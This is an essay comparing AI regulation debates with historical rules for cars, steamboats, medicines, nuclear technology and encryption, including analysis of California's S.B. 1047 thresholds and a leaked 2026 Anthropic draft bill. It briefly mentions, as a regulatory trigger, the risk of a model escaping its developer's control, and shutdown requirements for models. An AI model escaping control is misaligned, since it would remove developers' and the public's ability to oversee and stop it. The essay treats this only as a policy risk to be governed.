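Writers who want governments to wait before regulating AI tend to cite the red flag laws for early automobiles, while those who want stronger rules tend to cite nuclear weapons, aircraft or steamboat boilers. Both groups get some of the history wrong, but these errors don't necessarily make their arguments wrong.

### The red flag in arguments for waiting

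Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, draws heavily on the red flag law in AEI's *Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025). Howell starts from a finding in psychology that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Howell argues that Victorian lawmakers did not understand engines, so they regulated them as if they were horses that might bolt. Howell thinks officials are now making the same mistake by applying methods designed for older, more predictable software to systems like ChatGPT.

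The Act's wording doesn't support this reading. The clause AEI quotes required the walker to warn people with horses and help the horses past. MPs feared that engines would frighten horses, which did happen, not that an engine would run away. Howell also claims that the law taught people to expect slow vehicles, so many more were hurt after its repeal. The article gives no figures, and American experience makes this explanation doubtful. There is no record of an American court punishing a motorist for driving without someone walking in front, yet road deaths there rose steeply as the number of cars grew.

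But regulators do make the mistake Howell describes. American reactor rules were based on pressurised-water designs long after engineers had proposed other coolants. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and sorted AI systems mainly by intended use. A chatbot has no single intended use, so legislators had to add separate rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act in 2024.

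In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Keith Lindsey, a law student at Washington University in St. Louis, compares the Red Flag Acts with a California AI bill. Lindsey writes in the main text that the Acts did far more harm than good and that by 1896 "the damage had been done" to Britain's car industry. In a footnote, Lindsey adds that proving this is beyond the article's scope and that the argument depends only on people having believed it. One of the sources for that belief is the Commons debate of April 1865, held before the 1865 Act was passed and two decades before Benz's car.

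Lindsey also calls the limits of four and two miles an hour the world's first speed limits, although the 1861 Act had already set limits of ten and five. The article dates the end of the flag requirement to 1896 instead of 1878. It relies on a 2015 newspaper column for the claim that carriage operators and railways lobbied for the Act, but it was engine makers and farmers who organised for the Bill, to escape daytime bans. The history supports a narrower warning, about broad definitions and the failure to revise them.

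The case for waiting doesn't depend on the red flag example. Dickinson and Frazier argue that statutes are "sticky" because companies reorganise around them and compliance becomes a business with its own defenders. They add that one large state's law can spread across the country. California's flammability rule for furniture, adopted in 1975 and not replaced until 2013, became in effect a national standard. Manufacturers met it with flame retardants whose health risks became clear only later. This is good evidence of lock-in, though padded furniture was not a new technology.

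Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the courts, but court-made law can deter innovation too. *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025), a National Law Review opinion article that argues for pausing state AI laws, cites a study of medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply when the companies that supplied polymers for them faced a higher risk of lawsuits. The article also gives a hypothetical example in which early fears about aviation led to rules that stifled the jet engine. The real history is less helpful to its case, because the United States began licensing aircraft and pilots in 1926 and its airlines were flying jets by the end of the 1950s.

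### Steamboats, medicines and aircraft

Lindsey also describes a case that supports stronger rules. In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. Judges appointed the inspectors, who had to understand steamboats but have no financial interest in building them, and few people met both conditions. Inspectors had to make sure that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but the law defined neither word. In 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Thirty-three days later Congress passed a stricter Act, which listed permitted boiler materials and required inspectors to test boilers with pressurised water and pilots and engineers to obtain licences.

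Lindsey concludes from the history of steamboat regulation that AI needs precise technical rules and a central expert agency. But the first Act was vague and came in 1838, 31 years after Robert Fulton's steamboat travelled up the Hudson, so this history offers little evidence about early rules. Lindsey says the 1852 Act "undoubtedly" made steamboats safer but gives no accident figures, and the source for accidents after 1852 is a book published in 1846.

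The steamboat laws failed when they were vague, while the red flag law failed partly because it set a precise limit of four miles an hour, which suited only slow machines. Most of this difference comes from the form of the rule, since an inspector can pressure-test a boiler of any design. For AI, the closest equivalent of the pressure test is an evaluation of what a model can do.

Lindsey's history of medicines supports the same point. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 dealt with the accuracy of labels, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that it did not forbid false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress did not require manufacturers to prove that new drugs were safe until 1938. Lindsey compares this with AI rules based on the computing power that went into a model instead of what the model can do.

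Aviation has a reporting system that helps regulators learn. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes how airlines and manufacturers send incident reports to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which circulates them anonymously. A government programme for sharing cyber threats worked less well, because many companies joined but few contributed anything useful. The usual argument for delay, that regulators should wait until they know more, is weak against a duty to report incidents, because regulators would learn from the reports and the duty would impose little burden if the incidents turned out to be minor.

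### The argument from permanent harm

The law professor Abiri (2025) makes the broadest case for strong early rules in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which rejects the idea that the United States must give up safety rules to stay ahead of China. On a popular public ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. A country that drops its safety rules for speed may therefore gain a lead of only months while risking permanent damage from a dangerous model.

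The argument for precautionary rules is strong if governments can repeal them, because even a fairly small chance of permanent harm can then justify acting early. But Abiri also says that such rules have few downsides even if very advanced AI never arrives. That is true only of rules that cost little or are easy to repeal, and Abiri concedes that the American banking reforms of 2010 cost over $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks.

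The historical support is weak too. Abiri writes that the history of nuclear power and other technologies shows regulation strengthening a country's technological lead, but the footnote cites a review of research on environmental rules. American reactors are a poor example because their rising cost ended new orders for decades.

Abiri's evidence from China is more useful. Baidu, a technology company, had to hold back its chatbot for about six months in 2023 while regulators assessed it. Once regulators had standardised the paperwork, most other leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks. This resembles Stern's finding that the first company with a new type of medical device waits longest for approval. Early rules may therefore burden the first companies heavily for a short time, and later ones much less.

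### Weapons control and power-plant licensing

"Nuclear regulation" can mean either weapons control or plant licensing. Weapons control tries to keep countries from building bombs, mainly by tracking uranium and plutonium. Plant licensing tries to prevent reactor accidents. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian material into weapons. It also publishes safety standards, but national regulators license the plants.

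Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a similar agency for AI in 2023. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) treats the nuclear case as one of weapons control and finds it a partial success. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but by Vermeer's count only ten have ever had them. Vermeer thinks the model could suit AI if the technology poses serious risks that governments agree on, takes large resources to build, and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor.

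*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and distinguishes the two meanings. Most studies of an "IAEA for AI" also stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, private companies lead the work, and governments don't share a view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Many authors therefore propose controlling advanced computer chips, which come from only a few suppliers. But chips are harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also copy them, which isn't possible with nuclear material.

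A newer group of works in Hatz's review models AI rules on nuclear plant licensing. They propose that AI developers show that risks are below a set limit, as reactor owners must, and that a single outside body check. Hatz calls this group quite optimistic. The review's summary of these works covers audits, liability and incident reports, but not what happened to the cost of American reactors. Anyone who borrows from plant licensing needs to explain how AI rules would avoid constant changes during development and requirements set without weighing their cost.

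Critics mix up the two histories as well. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) blames central control by the AEC and NRC for the slowdown in American reactor building, and so warns against any single agency or treaty for AI. But reactor licensing doesn't show how a treaty on dangerous models would work, and France built reactors more cheaply under even more central control. The article's better example is electricity, which governments regulated through separate rules for things like house wiring and toasters rather than one code for everything electrical. That approach seems sensible for most uses of AI, but it is less convincing for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the danger exists before anyone has built a product with it.

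Vermeer also describes American export controls on encryption, which are a better warning than the red flag law for people who fear early rules on software. From the 1970s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad got it anyway, and some evidence suggests that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals. The government lifted most of the restrictions within a few years of a critical report in 1996. By then engineers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards. In 2023, more than twenty years after most of the controls ended, researchers found security holes linked to that practice in a radio system that emergency services use.

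### How closely the old technologies resemble AI

| | Early road vehicles | Power reactors | Nuclear weapons | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Decades from traction engine to car | Plants grew several times larger in a decade | Slow after the 1950s | New models every few months |
| Reversing the harm | Authorities can take vehicles off the road | Owners can shut plants, but contamination lasts | Impossible after use | Companies can switch off a service but cannot recall published weights |
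| Physical chokepoint | None | Sites and fuel | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Number of developers | Hundreds | Four American manufacturers | Ten countries | A handful in front, many close behind |
| Cost of entry | A workshop | $66 million for one plant in 1963 | A national programme | Over $100 million in 2024, but perhaps $6 million to come close in 2025 |

Because AI changes quickly, premature rules and late ones are both more harmful. Britain's useless flag rule lasted thirteen years while traction engines changed slowly. A bad AI rule that lasted as long would cover dozens of generations of models. But if lawmakers wait for several years of evidence, as Congress did with cars, that evidence will be about obsolete models.

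Whether governments can undo the harm depends on how a company releases its model. A company can withdraw a model that people use through its own computers, but nobody can withdraw one once its weights are published. The case for early rules is therefore stronger for publishing weights than for running a service. Rules on publishing would also do the most damage to small companies, many of which build on free models.

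The nuclear comparison is weakest on barriers to entry. A country without uranium cannot build a bomb by improving its mathematics, but AI developers have repeatedly matched an expensive model with far less computing power. Abiri notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, excluding other development costs, on chips whose performance American export rules had limited. Controlling chips can slow rivals down, but it keeps a given capability out of reach for much less time than controlling uranium does.

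### Was S.B. 1047 a premature rule?

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the AI bill that critics most often compare with the red flag laws. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. It would have required developers of the largest models to assess the risk of catastrophe and be able to shut a model down. It would have covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered modified versions of such a model if the further training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

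In 2024 the two thresholds for new models were roughly equivalent, but computing gets cheaper every year. Lindsey cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. The table assumes a steady fall of about 28 percent a year between those figures.

| Year | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest training run for a new model that the bill would cover |
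|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 1.0 × 10^26 operations |
| 2025 | $112 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $81 million | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 2027 | $59 million | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $43 million | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | $31 million | 3.2 × 10^26 |

From 2026 the price threshold determines which developers are covered, and by 2029 a developer could use three times as much computing power as in 2024 without being covered. Prices may have fallen faster than this. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was reportedly trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations for only a few tens of millions of dollars in early 2025, though Lindsey calls the claim debatable.

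Better training methods would have opened a larger gap in the bill's coverage. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was trained with about 3 percent of the operations and 6 percent of the spending set as the bill's threshold, yet it outscored the leading models of a few months earlier on one test of general ability. An early draft of the bill would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold, but legislators removed that clause under industry pressure. The clause would have continued to cover capable models as methods improved, but it would also have covered more small developers each year as they learned to match older models cheaply.

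From January 2027, the bill would have let a state agency change the number of operations but not the $100 million threshold. The agency could therefore have exempted more models but could not have covered any that cost less than $100 million. Britain's 1896 Act had a similar flaw, since officials could change most of its rules but could not raise the 14-mile-an-hour limit that Parliament had set in the statute.

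Dickinson and Frazier make the opposite complaint, that thresholds like this one soon catch many more models than legislators intended. Both complaints can be true, because each year more companies spend $100 million on a model and models that cost less than that become more capable. Newsom also warned in his veto message that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, had argued a month earlier that no regulation can reach such models. A more practical defence of the threshold is that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models, so a law covering only those would give some warning, perhaps only a few months, before cheaper copies arrive.

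A start-up would have had to comply with the bill only if it spent more than $100 million on training a new model or more than $10 million on adapting a covered one. Critics said the bill would crush start-ups, and their better argument was that fear of lawsuits would stop large companies from publishing models that start-ups use for free. The study of implant suppliers makes that plausible, because in that case legal risk to suppliers reduced innovation among their customers.

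On this evidence, S.B. 1047 was more likely to become useless than oppressive. The red flag law did harm by covering light vehicles that Parliament had never considered, whereas this bill would have missed more and more of the models it was meant to cover. The bill probably doesn't meet the definition of a premature rule, because its costs would have fallen mainly on a few rich companies and waiting had risks too. Nobody can be sure, since the bill never took effect.

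California's next attempt, S.B. 53 of 2025, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the training-cost test. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This exempts small companies from those duties, but not large companies that train their models cheaply. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year.

Dickinson and Frazier recommend "sunrise" clauses, which stop a law from taking effect until regulators are ready to enforce it. Europe's AI Act set fixed dates instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Legislators had evidently set the deadlines too early, but the Commission moved to change them less than a year and a half after the Act came into force, so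 this law was easier to revise than Dickinson and Frazier would predict.

### Do AI companies want rules that protect them?

Opponents of S.B. 1047 also warned that it would shield large developers such as OpenAI and Google from competition. The companies' public requests do not fit that warning well. Abiri reports that in March 2025 both urged the federal government to keep rules light so that the United States could stay ahead of China. Google complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to risks. Abiri accuses the companies of using national security as an excuse to avoid oversight, which is a different charge from wanting rules that keep rivals out.

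The dispute sharpened in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

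Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress. Hashim argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law, and that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observed that the leak put a company known for promoting safety on the defensive.

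Anthropic told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies" it had advocated openly since June. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published proposals as a bill. He said the draft left out some measures Anthropic would like in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new to write as legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it will settle for. Anthropic has said it will revise the text.

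Under the draft, only developers of leading models would pay for evaluations, and replacing many state laws with one federal law could help small companies most, because the cost of learning each law depends little on a company's size. These terms don't look like an attempt to raise rivals' costs. But a company can also benefit from a weak law that takes the place of a stronger one. The closer precedent is the meatpackers of 1906, who accepted federal inspection after they had removed the parts of the bill they disliked most.

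The best argument for a limited bill is that it could pass soon. Evaluators would start work, and Congress would know more when it wrote a stronger law. But Congress might not return to the subject for years. Steamboat inspectors worked under the vague law of 1838 for fourteen years, until another famous wreck forced a change. State legislatures could fill the gaps in a weak federal law sooner, except where it overrides state law. Congress could reduce the risk of lasting gaps by letting states legislate again after a few years unless it votes to renew the override.
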